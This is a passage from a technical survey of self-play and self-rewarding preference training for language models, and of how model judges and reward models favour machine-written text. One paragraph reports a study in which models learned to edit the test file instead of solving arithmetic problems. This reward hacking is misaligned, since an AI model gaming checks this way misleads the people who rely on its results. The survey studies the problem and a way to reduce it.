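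Their method, T-SPIN, makes two changes. It drops the starting model from the loss, as CPO does in translation, and it adds a third text to each pair, an answer $y_0$ that the original model wrote before any self-play. With $y_h$ for the reference and $y_t$ for the current model's answer, the loss at their default settings is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_h)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\big)+0.1\,\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big].$$

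The second term still gives the model a training signal when $y_t$ has become hard to distinguish from $y_h$. It also softens the rule that model text always loses, because $y_t$ is the preferred text in that term. The method assumes that later answers are better than earlier ones, without checking that $y_t$ is better than $y_0$.

| Training | References | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (Zephyr after SFT) | – | 38.56 |
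| Further SFT | 50,000 | 40.65 |
| Further SFT | 200,000 | 42.01 |
| SPIN, round 3 (its best) | 50,000 | 41.14 |
| SPIN, round 5 | 50,000 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN, round 2 | 50,000 | 42.56 |
| T-SPIN, round 5 | 50,000 | 43.47 |

T-SPIN improved in every round and beat SFT with a quarter of the references. Without the third text, it reached only 41.79 after five rounds, so the old answers account for much of the gain. However, the comparison of 50,000 with 200,000 references favors T-SPIN, because its starting model, this version of Zephyr, had already been trained with SFT on all 200,000 dialogues. (Wang and colleagues also report gains on the plain Mistral model, which had not had this training.) Most of T-SPIN's lead over SFT comes from IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions. On the other nine benchmarks, T-SPIN's average was 0.2 points below that of SFT on the full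 set after two rounds and 0.3 points above it after five.

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the same group, keeps the starting model but changes how the texts enter the loss. It scores the reference and the model's answer separately, as a classifier would, instead of scoring the difference between them. If the two texts are identical, one term raises the text's probability and the other lowers it, and they balance at the probability the model already assigns to that text. With 50,000 references, SPACE also beat SFT with 200,000, and its scores held steady over rounds in which SPIN's peaked and fell.

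Simpler measures help too. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) noticed that SPIN's published code takes half the rejected answers from each of the two latest models, whereas the published algorithm uses only the latest. Chen and colleagues mention this reuse of the previous round's pairs in their experimental set-up. On Gemma-2B, a small Google model, Alami and colleagues' variant of SPIN averaged 47.60 after three rounds with the mixture and 46.69 without it. The version without the mixture had barely improved on its first-round score of 46.63.

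That variant penalises the model for moving away from the original model as well as from the previous round's. It does this by replacing the starting model in the loss with a blend, $p_t^{\alpha}\,p_{\text{base}}^{1-\alpha}$. The penalty helped on some kinds of conversation in MT-Bench, but only when it was small. When $\alpha$ was below 0.8, the model stayed so close to the original that it barely improved, and the reported results use 0.95. Drawing rejected answers from all earlier models, known in game theory as fictitious play, gave slightly better writing and slightly worse reasoning.

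### A separate discriminator and a check for correctness

SPIN builds the test for human-likeness into the language model. The alternative is to train a separate network, a discriminator, to tell human text from the model's, and to use its verdict as a reward. Zeng and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, TextGAIL. A discriminator on its own has the same weakness as SPIN, since it marks down a good answer for being unlike the references. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine it with a check for correctness:

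$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[\,y\text{ is correct}\,]\cdot D(y,x),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote $y$. An incorrect answer earns nothing, however human it looks. Among correct answers, the more human-looking ones earn more. The language model learns from this reward by reinforcement learning while the discriminator keeps training on its latest answers.

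The reward also protects variety. An ideal discriminator outputs $D=\rho/(\rho+\pi)$, where $\rho$ is how often people produce something and $\pi$ is how often the model does. Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone and 50% of the model's do. A discriminator that judges by tone alone gives an ominous story $0.1/0.6$, or 0.17, and any other story $0.9/1.4$, or 0.64. The model gains by writing fewer ominous stories until the shares match, when every story gets 0.5. A fixed judge that scores ominous stories higher would keep rewarding them.

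Damani and colleagues tested the method on fixing bugs in Python programs, using 22,000 human-written fixes as references and unit tests to check correctness. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same gain as from training on the tests alone. But the model trained only on the tests rewrote whole programs, despite an explicit instruction not to, while adding the discriminator kept edits about as small as people's. SFT alone and the discriminator alone also taught small edits but did little for accuracy, even though the human fixes were all correct. This counts against treating human text as a complete target, at least for tasks in which a reader can't easily see what makes an answer right.

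Stories can't be checked with unit tests, so a story passed if a model judge preferred it to a human story on the same prompt. The human stories were 25,000 popular ones from Reddit. The judge rewarded beating the human story, while the discriminator rewarded resembling it, and these goals conflict. GPT-5.5, which took no part in training, preferred the starting model's stories to the human ones 2% of the time, and those of the model trained with both rewards 22% of the time. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less variety. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, and about 30% were overwritten, a fault almost absent from human stories and from the other models' output. Adding the discriminator therefore lowered the win rate a little but preserved most of the range of human storytelling. SFT did worst, lowering the win rate and producing incoherent,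 repetitive stories.

The most striking result comes from an arithmetic task that involved no human text, where the model could pass by editing the test file instead of solving the problem. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated this way. Models trained with SFT and then on the test result alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty to keep them near the demonstrations. The penalty works token by token, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating started to spread early in that training, then collapsed, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it as typical of the model.

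Training against a moving discriminator is unstable, and Damani and colleagues say they reduced the problem without eliminating it. Training was least stable when the discriminator read whole stories. The discriminator then relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Training became steadier when another model summarised each story's plot, style and tone and the discriminator saw only the summaries. This departs from SPIN, which treats every difference from the human text as an error, because the developers decide which differences count when they write the prompt for the summaries.

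## The case for letting the model judge its own answers

SPIN can't improve a model whose answers already match the human references. Asking people to compare answers allows further improvement, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. But Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that human judgement also limits improvement, and that superhuman models will need superhuman feedback. A reward model fitted to human preferences may judge no better than the people who supplied them, and developers usually freeze it before training the language model, so it can't improve during that training.

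One proposal is to train a single model to both write answers and judge them. Scoring an answer is itself a task of following instructions, so a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at scoring. Better scoring should then improve its next batch of training data.

Even if human feedback has a ceiling, a model's own feedback doesn't necessarily have a higher one. The case for self-rewarding training therefore depends on whether the judge improves from round to round, and what it gets better at.

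### From human examples to self-made pairs

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, before any chat training, and from Open Assistant, a collection of prompts with several human-written answers that people had ranked. They used 3,200 top-ranked answers for ordinary SFT and another 1,630 examples to teach the model to judge. Each judging example contained a prompt, a human answer, a short assessment and a score out of five. Open Assistant had only rankings, so an earlier SFT model wrote the assessments and scores, and the team kept those that matched the human rankings.

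After that, the model makes its own pairs. A separate, fixed chat model generates new prompts. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt, scores each answer three times, and ranks them by average score. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal. DPO on these pairs produces the next model, which writes and scores the next batch. The first batch had 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Adding only the best answers as examples to imitate did not help, so here too the model needed rejected answers to learn from.

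The scheme uses human text only at the start, as answers to imitate and answers to score. Neither answer in a DPO pair is written by a human, so the doctor's reply about the eardrum could never be the rejected answer. It could help train the first model, but it would not be used after that.

The scoring prompt still favours machine style. An answer earns its first three points for being relevant, covering much of the question and answering the basics usefully, even if it reads like a blog or a search result. The fourth point requires an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", and the fifth requires one that an AI assistant has tailored expertly to the question. If the prompt is read literally, the doctor's reply could earn at most three points, however accurate it was. In the training loop, this wording favours whichever of the model's own answers sounds most like an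 assistant.

The format of the prompt also matters a lot. With this prompt, the SFT model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as people did 65.1% of the time. With a different five-point prompt, the same model agreed with people 26.6% of the time, presumably because it gave many answers the same score.

### Results over three iterations

Yuan and colleagues count training on the human examples as the first of three iterations, so the table covers two rounds of self-rewarding. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

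| | Win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 (human examples only) | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Iteration 2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Iteration 3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. They also ran a human evaluation on 50 prompts, in which the later models beat the SFT baseline by growing margins. They rated the answers themselves without knowing which model had written each one, though the length must often have been a clue.

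The agreement column is the most direct evidence that the judge improves. Most of the improvement came from training on human-ranked examples, which raised the SFT model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3.0 points. The test set has only 541 examples, and it uses answers that people wrote. In the loop, the judge chooses between its own answers, which are probably harder to tell apart, so a better score on human answers doesn't show that it got better at judging its own.

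Other skills stayed level or declined. Between the first and third iterations, accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, and accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. The training also relied on an outside model. Every 200 steps, Claude 2, made by another company, compared the latest answers with earlier ones, and the researchers used its judgments to decide when to stop training.

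### Correcting for length

A later version of AlpacaEval estimates what the win rate would be if length gave no advantage. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) reran self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Over three rounds, the raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled rate peaked at 26.7% after one round and then fell to 24.0%, about where it had started, so nearly all of this model's apparent progress came from longer answers.

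Later methods therefore correct for length when they build the pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a small penalty from an answer's score for every character. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones without the penalty, and 21 characters shorter with it. The penalty also accounted for most of the benefit. One round of training on self-made pairs raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 13.3% without the penalty, and to 18.9% with it.

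### Training the judge

Self-rewarding training never directly rewards good judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) has the model judge its own judgements as well as its answers. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most and had the model compare its judgements of that answer in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the judgement with the best record over the one with the worst, alongside the usual training on pairs of answers.

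After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length correction but without training the judge reached 35.5%, so judge training contributed about four points.

It is less clear that the judge improved. On 170 pairs of answers from the original model, its agreement with GPT-4 was 56.0% before training and 57.4% after four rounds, while guessing would give 50%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last. The judge of judgements also became biased toward higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% one round later. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and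 name these biases among the obstacles to going further.

### Two judges inside one model

A model trained with DPO provides a second judge that needs no prompt, the implicit reward from the first section. Anyone with both the trained model and the starting model can calculate it for any text. Zhou and colleagues compared this implicit reward with the prompted judge over three rounds of self-rewarding on Mistral-7B. The two disagreed on about half of all pairs, which is the rate expected by chance.

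They disagreed almost as often on pairs the model had just trained on. There, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the labels from the previous round's judge, so the new judge was disagreeing with about half of those labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge may have improved and was correcting earlier mistakes, or that it may never have been reliable. The second explanation fits their other results better. On the parts of a standard test for reward models where the prompted judge gave a clear preference, it was right about 50% of the time for Mistral-7B and 60% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

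Their method trains the two judges to agree and runs DPO only on the pairs where they do. On the reward-model test, verdicts on which the two agreed were more accurate than those of either judge alone. The judges can still agree on a wrong verdict, since both are part of the same model and can share its mistakes.

Chen, Liu and colleagues replaced the prompted judge with the implicit reward, which varies continuously. A score from 0 to 5 is too coarse when all the answers are decent. They had the model write 16 answers to each prompt and picked the best and worst by implicit reward minus the length penalty. On 500 pairs, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data.

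The table gives length-controlled win rates for the three methods. "Plain" is self-rewarding with a prompted judge, as each team reran it.

| Method and starting model | Rounds | Before | Plain | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4 | 22.9% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3 | 22–24% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-DPO | 2 | 18.2% | 21.8% | 27.6% |

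The plain version did well only in the first row, where it already included a length correction. All of these figures also depend on a GPT-4 model as the grader.

### Judging mathematics step by step

Self-rewarding gives little help with mathematics, where one score for a long solution can't show which step went wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the model judge each step instead. The model writes six candidates for each next step and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The solution then continues from the chosen step.

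They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math models, averaging accuracy over six benchmarks. At 72 billion parameters, the step-by-step version rose from 55.9% after SFT to 60.6% after three rounds, while ordinary self-rewarding fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. Much of this contrast comes from a few problems, because two of the benchmarks are competitions with only 30 and 40 problems, and each counts for a sixth of the average. Solving eight more competition problems accounts for about four-fifths of the step-by-step version's gain, and solving three fewer accounts for the ordinary version's entire decline. On the larger benchmarks, the step-by-step version gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points.

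The model's ability to judge also came partly from outside sources. Zhang and colleagues first trained a separate model on PRM800K, a dataset of human verdicts on individual steps in mathematical solutions, and used that model to find good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1 then wrote the judgements and explanations used to train the Qwen models to compare steps.

The other methods also have an *anchor*, meaning outside information that the trained model cannot alter. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through Meta's own preference training, which used human comparisons, before it judged anything. Chen, Liu and colleagues mix the original preference data back into each round, and a half-and-half mix worked best. These data come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the answers, although they describe them as human preferences. Even then, they saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. In "self-rewarding"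 training, the model labels the new pairs itself, but its standards for judging them still come largely from people or stronger models.

### A theory of why self-rewarding works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they call the first rigorous guarantees for the method. Their model has no scoring prompt. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Putting this into the RLHF solution from the first section shows what an ideal round does:

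$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Each round of training shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45%. With $\beta=1$, each round squares the odds, so the wrong answer's share rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96% over four rounds. If the right answer had started at 55%, it would have reached 96% instead.

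The theory measures how confident the initial model is with a "policy condition number", $\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1/\pi_0(y_0^*\mid x)\big]$, where $y_0^*$ is the model's most likely answer to a prompt. If that answer always has a probability of 50%, $\kappa_0$ is 2. The number grows quickly with answer length. If the answers have 100 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of at most 90%, $\kappa_0$ is at least 37,000. Fu and colleagues prove that a single round of training on $n$ self-generated examples can fail when $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$. In the worst case, whatever algorithm is used, the model still gives its most likely answer a probability of 50% or less on a substantial share of prompts.

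Their main theorem covers $T$ rounds. It assumes that the class of models in use contains the ideal solution and that $\beta$ is small, at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. It also assumes that the favourite answer's probability never falls below some $c>0$, for any prompt in any round, and that its log-probability always exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\gamma>0$. Then, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

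$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\Big).$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model does not yet put nearly all its probability on its most likely answer. More examples per round reduce this share. The initial model appears only in the last term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor initial model.

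Their definitions don't support that conclusion. The minimum $c$ covers every round, including round zero, so the initial model's most likely answer has a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt, and $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The last term is therefore never larger than the one before it, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If the initial model's most likely answer has a very low probability on some prompt, $c$ is tiny, and the term $1/\sqrt{cn}$ stays large however many rounds follow.

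The initial model also matters in a way that $\kappa_0$ doesn't measure. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so under ideal training the initial model's most likely answer stays the most likely. Training can raise the probability of a correct answer that already ranks first, but if a wrong answer ranks first, training makes that answer more likely instead.

So the theorem guarantees, at best, that a model will come to consistently give the answer it was already most likely to give, whether or not that answer is good. This would make a model more dependable if it usually finds the right solution but sometimes makes mistakes, and Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But the theorem gives no reason to expect feedback that surpasses human judgement, and Fu and colleagues describe the early rounds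 as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". It also has little bearing on the method of Yuan and colleagues, in which a prompted judge can give a high score to an answer the model was unlikely to write.

### Self-judging in Kimi K2

At least one large released model was trained partly by judging its own answers. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has more than a trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), its developers used automatic checks for tasks such as mathematics and code, and let the model judge its own answers on tasks without such checks, such as creative writing. Kimi's announcement of the model gives research reports as another example of a task without an automatic check.

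K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria are general, such as clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone, and staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. The critic first learned to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the answers the critic ranks highly, without comparing them with a human reference.

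Unlike the judge in the original self-rewarding loop, K2's critic keeps training on tasks with checkable results while it judges answers to other tasks. The developers argue that this ties its more subjective judgments to objective evidence. That is plausible for judgments of factual accuracy and reasoning, which matter in research reports as well as proofs, but checking proofs seems less likely to teach a critic which of two stories is better.

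By 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind human votes. Those votes are better evidence than a GPT-4 win rate, but they reflect the whole model, so they can't show how much self-judging contributed.

The developers also tried to block some easy ways of scoring well with the critic. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, or explain why it is a good answer. The criteria also penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single, decisive answer, and the report acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should as a result. On the eardrum question, such a critic could favour reply A, which gives scar tissue as the cause, over reply B, which leaves the cause open until a doctor has looked.

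## The case that human text loses because the judge is a model

Kimi K2's developers wrote rules against answers that flatter the user, but developers can only write rules against weaknesses they have noticed. Sceptics of machine-made rankings think model judges have a broader weakness, a preference for text written the way models write. If so, a model judge comparing a human reference with a model's answer would partly reward machine prose as well as quality, and DPO would then push the trained model further towards that prose.

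A high win rate for machine text doesn't show that human text loses because the judge is a model, since the machine text may be better. Sceptics need a measure of quality that doesn't come from a model.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, used people's choices as that measure. They borrowed their design from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They kept the item on offer the same and varied whether a person or a language model wrote its description.

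The human texts described 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models wrote competing versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. For each product, GPT-4 reduced the seller's description to a list of features, without the sales prose. The writing model then worked from the title and that list. For each paper, the writing model read everything except the abstract and wrote a new one. It had a word limit, because its abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the originals. For each film, it received only the title and the year.

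The same five models then recommended one of two products, or picked one of two papers for a literature review or one of two films to buy. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order, and the prompt didn't identify the writers. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, also chose between the human texts and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of choices that went to the item with the model's description.

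| Writer and item | People | Models | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Most of the evidence comes from the product descriptions. People usually preferred the seller's own description, while the models nearly always preferred GPT-4's. If both groups saw the same pairs, they must have disagreed on at least 53% of them, ignoring ties. Taking the human choices as correct, a preference dataset labelled by these models would therefore mark the wrong answer as "chosen" about half the time.

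People also leaned towards GPT-4's text for papers and films, so the model judges mostly exaggerated a preference that people shared. The films are also a poor test of style. Wikipedia's editors wrote the human summaries, while the models wrote theirs from memory, so the summaries could differ in plot as well as in prose.

Showing each pair in both orders makes the comparison fair, but it can also hide part of a preference. A judge that always picks the first item will pick the machine text 50% of the time, even if it would otherwise prefer it. Laurito and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that picks the first item 80% of the time and, in the remaining 20%, picks the machine text nine times out of ten. Its measured preference for machine text is only 58%. Among the judges they tested, Llama picked the first product 73% of the time and GPT-4 picked the first film just as often, so the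 models' column may understate their preference.

The human test is the weakest part of the experiment. Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary and say its findings are not definitive. The assistants were not real shoppers, and six people per item type is a small sample for setting a standard of quality.

### Yu's letter and the reply

Two months later, the journal published a critical letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), which accepts that the findings matter but questions what they mean. The judges had no information about who wrote each text, so they may have responded to surface regularities of style without recognizing that an AI wrote it. The human texts may also have been less polished, especially if amateurs wrote them. And if developers train models to imitate effective communication, a model's preference for such text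 may reflect efficiency more than prejudice.

Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answer that sellers often hire professionals to write their descriptions and that researchers put a lot of effort into abstracts. They included human choosers because machine text might communicate better, and they count as bias only the amount by which models' preference for machine text exceeds people's. They argue that "effective" loses its meaning without people as the standard. The result could also be described as models communicating with AI agents better than humans do, which is the risk they set out to study.

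They largely agree with Yu about style. They suggest that the characteristic AI style has a halo effect, raising a judge's opinion of whatever the text describes. They still consider this a mistake, because prose style is poor evidence that a product is good.

For preference training, it matters little whether a judge responds to style or to authorship, because a model trained on labels that depend on style learns style either way. A halo effect would also do less harm here than in shopping, where a judge should look past the prose describing a product, because style is a legitimate part of what makes an answer good.

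Yu's point about quality is harder to dismiss, because the reply depends on people being a fair standard, and they may have a bias of their own. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compared raters in global health, found that people's odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high when another person had written the answer. The equivalent figures for models rating answers from their own family were 1.66 for Gemini, 1.23 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for MedGemma, which rated its own family lower. If people favour human writing beyond its merits, the gap between people and models overstates the models' bias. But the figures for models only measure favouritism towards their own family. A judge could rate its own family's answers the same as other models' and still prefer all of them to human text.

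Much of this dispute could be avoided by using a case in which the human work is known to be better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes close. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. These models are far newer than the ones Laurito and colleagues tested, so the problem has not disappeared as models improved. However, the finding concerns each model's own output, and a judge that favours its own output may not favour that of other models. A later section covers a 2026 re-analysis of Laurito and colleagues' results that addresses this distinction.

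### Summaries that share few words with the human one

If judges respond to machine style, their preference for model text should be strongest when the two texts are least alike. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, looked for this pattern in summaries of news stories and how-to articles. To largely rule out length as an explanation, they kept 562 articles whose human summaries were 95 to 105 words long and told five models to summarize each article in about 100 words. Nine models with about 1 to 12 billion parameters then picked the better summary in each pair. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a summary won if the judge picked it both times. Otherwise, the pair was a tie.

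Fang and colleagues measured similarity by averaging two versions of BLEU and two of ROUGE, metrics that count shared words and phrases. Ordinary machine summaries never scored above 0.55. To get closer matches, the team had models reword the human summary while keeping its longer phrases.

The judges rarely picked the human summary at any level of overlap. When overlap was low, they often picked the machine summary whichever came first. As overlap rose, ties became more common and the order of the summaries decided more of the verdicts. Mistral 7B picked the machine summary less than a quarter of the time once overlap passed 0.5. Only the smallest judge, Gemma 3 1B, didn't fit the pattern, though the other judges preferred its summaries to the human ones too.

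Part of this result would appear with any judge, because ties should increase when two texts are almost the same. It is more telling that the human summary seldom won when the texts differed, even against a model with 1 billion parameters.

Weak references could still explain why the human texts lost, because nobody asked people which summaries they preferred. The human texts in the news dataset are bullet-point highlights that journalists wrote for their stories. The models had instructions to cover the main points and key details in about a paragraph, and the judges saw the full article, so the models' summaries were better suited to the test.

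Whatever the cause, a pipeline that used these judges to label pairs would most clearly reject the human summaries worded least like a model's. A model could learn the most about how people write from those same summaries.

### Reward models as detectors of machine text

The judges discussed so far are chat models that answer a prompt, but reward models also favor model-written text. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found in *ReMoDetect* that a reward model gave higher scores to text from chat models than to text from people. The gap was large enough for the score to detect machine writing, although nobody had trained the reward model to do this.

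They measured it with AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 50% means that the scores carry no information and 100% means perfect separation. For stories by GPT-4 and by people, the AUROC was 92.8%. A developer who used this reward model to label random pairs of such stories would mark the human story as "rejected" about 13 times out of 14.

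The scores separated human from machine text less well outside stories. The AUROC averaged 79.0% over stories, news and biomedical text, which implies an average of about 72% for news and biomedical text. Lee and colleagues saw less separation on the expert-written biomedical texts, and suggest that developers do more preference training on everyday kinds of text. The scores of human and machine text also overlapped a good deal. At a cut-off that let through 1% of human texts, only 17% of GPT-4's texts passed.

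Three other reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, also scored machine stories higher than human ones, and the larger of the two Gemma models separated the two groups more clearly. This suggests that better reward models may not remove the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to preference training, which pushes a model towards text with a high estimated reward, so its answers score higher than anything people naturally write. They compare this to Go programs, which train to win and end up beating human experts. But the rules of Go determine who has won, while a reward model only estimates what people prefer, and a text can score well by exploiting errors in the estimate. *ReMoDetect* includes no human ratings of the stories, so its results could reflect either better writing or inflated scores.

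A simpler measure also raises doubts about the explanation. Lee and colleagues tried to detect GPT-4's text from its probability under an ordinary language model, without using a reward score. This measure did worse than the reward score on stories (85.5%), but its average over all three kinds of text was slightly higher (82.1%). Machine text is more predictable than human text, and a reward model could be responding partly to that.

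The team then trained the reward model to widen the gap. They took questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered, and trained the model to score ChatGPT's answer above the person's every time. To stop it from forgetting its earlier training, they penalised changes in its scores on the original preference data. They also had Llama 3 70B rephrase half of each human answer, and trained the model to rank these mixed texts between the human and ChatGPT answers. The average AUROC on GPT-4's text rose from 79.0% to 90.5% with the new pairs alone, to 95.5% with the penalty and to 97.9% with the mixed texts.

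These training pairs follow the same rule as Tsai and Chen's rewritten consultations, in which human text always loses. The reward model trained on them also worked beyond ChatGPT and question answering, with an AUROC of 99.5% at telling human stories from ones by Claude 3 Opus, a model from a different company. An ordinary classifier trained on the same questions and answers scored 24.1% on those stories, meaning it usually rated the human story as the more machine-like one. A developer who builds a reward model from pairs like these to teach empathy or clarity could therefore end up with one that rewards machine style in general.

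### Scores that depend on a particular model's style

"Machine style" may be too broad a term, since models from different families write differently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favour some of these styles over others. They took 4,800 answers from 24 language models to real users' prompts and measured how typical each answer was of each of ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

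A model's log-probability for an answer is not enough for this, because plain, common text is probable under every model. Fein and colleagues therefore compared each model with the rest:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(y\mid x),$$

where $s_m(y\mid x)$ is the log-probability that model $m$ gives the answer, divided by the answer's size in bytes. A positive value means that the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the other nine. If a reward model ignored style, its scores should have no systematic relation to this number.

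All five reward models in the test showed such a relation, including the one that led a standard leaderboard. The correlations were weak on average, at 0.08 to 0.12 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for individual language models. Fein and colleagues estimate that closeness to a single model's style can account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. They suspect that these correlations come from public preference datasets, in which the same families of models wrote many of the answers.

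This supports a narrower claim than the sceptics' main one. Every answer in the test came from a language model, and subtracting the median removes whatever style the ten models share. The results show that reward models favour some machine styles and penalise others, but not how they treat human references, which are often unlike any of those styles.

Two of the other biases that Fein and colleagues measured affect human text more directly. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they expressed doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, so a doctor who is rightly unsure would score lower for admitting it. The effect of length varied by model. An older reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave long answers higher scores, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias,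 sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Lee and colleagues probably used the older model for most of their experiments, so length may explain some of the separation they found.

### Subtracting a bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct these biases without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and calculates the score from the last layer of them. To find the part that encodes doubt, they fed in pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began with an expression of doubt. They averaged the activations for each kind and took the difference, which gives a direction $p$, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from the activations $h$ of any new answer before scoring it:

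$$h' = h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha=1$, nothing along that direction remains, so it can no longer affect the score.

The correction worked well for length, doubt and the position of an answer in a list. The length correction, built from school mathematics problems, also worked on a general benchmark, where it reduced the correlation between length and score in the older model from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and did not change with the doubt correction.

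Removing a single direction failed for sycophancy, the tendency to reward answers that agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, reward models that could pick the right one on their own still sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style as resistant to this method. They argue that such features are tangled up with real signs of quality and with one another, so removing one direction tends to shift the bias elsewhere.

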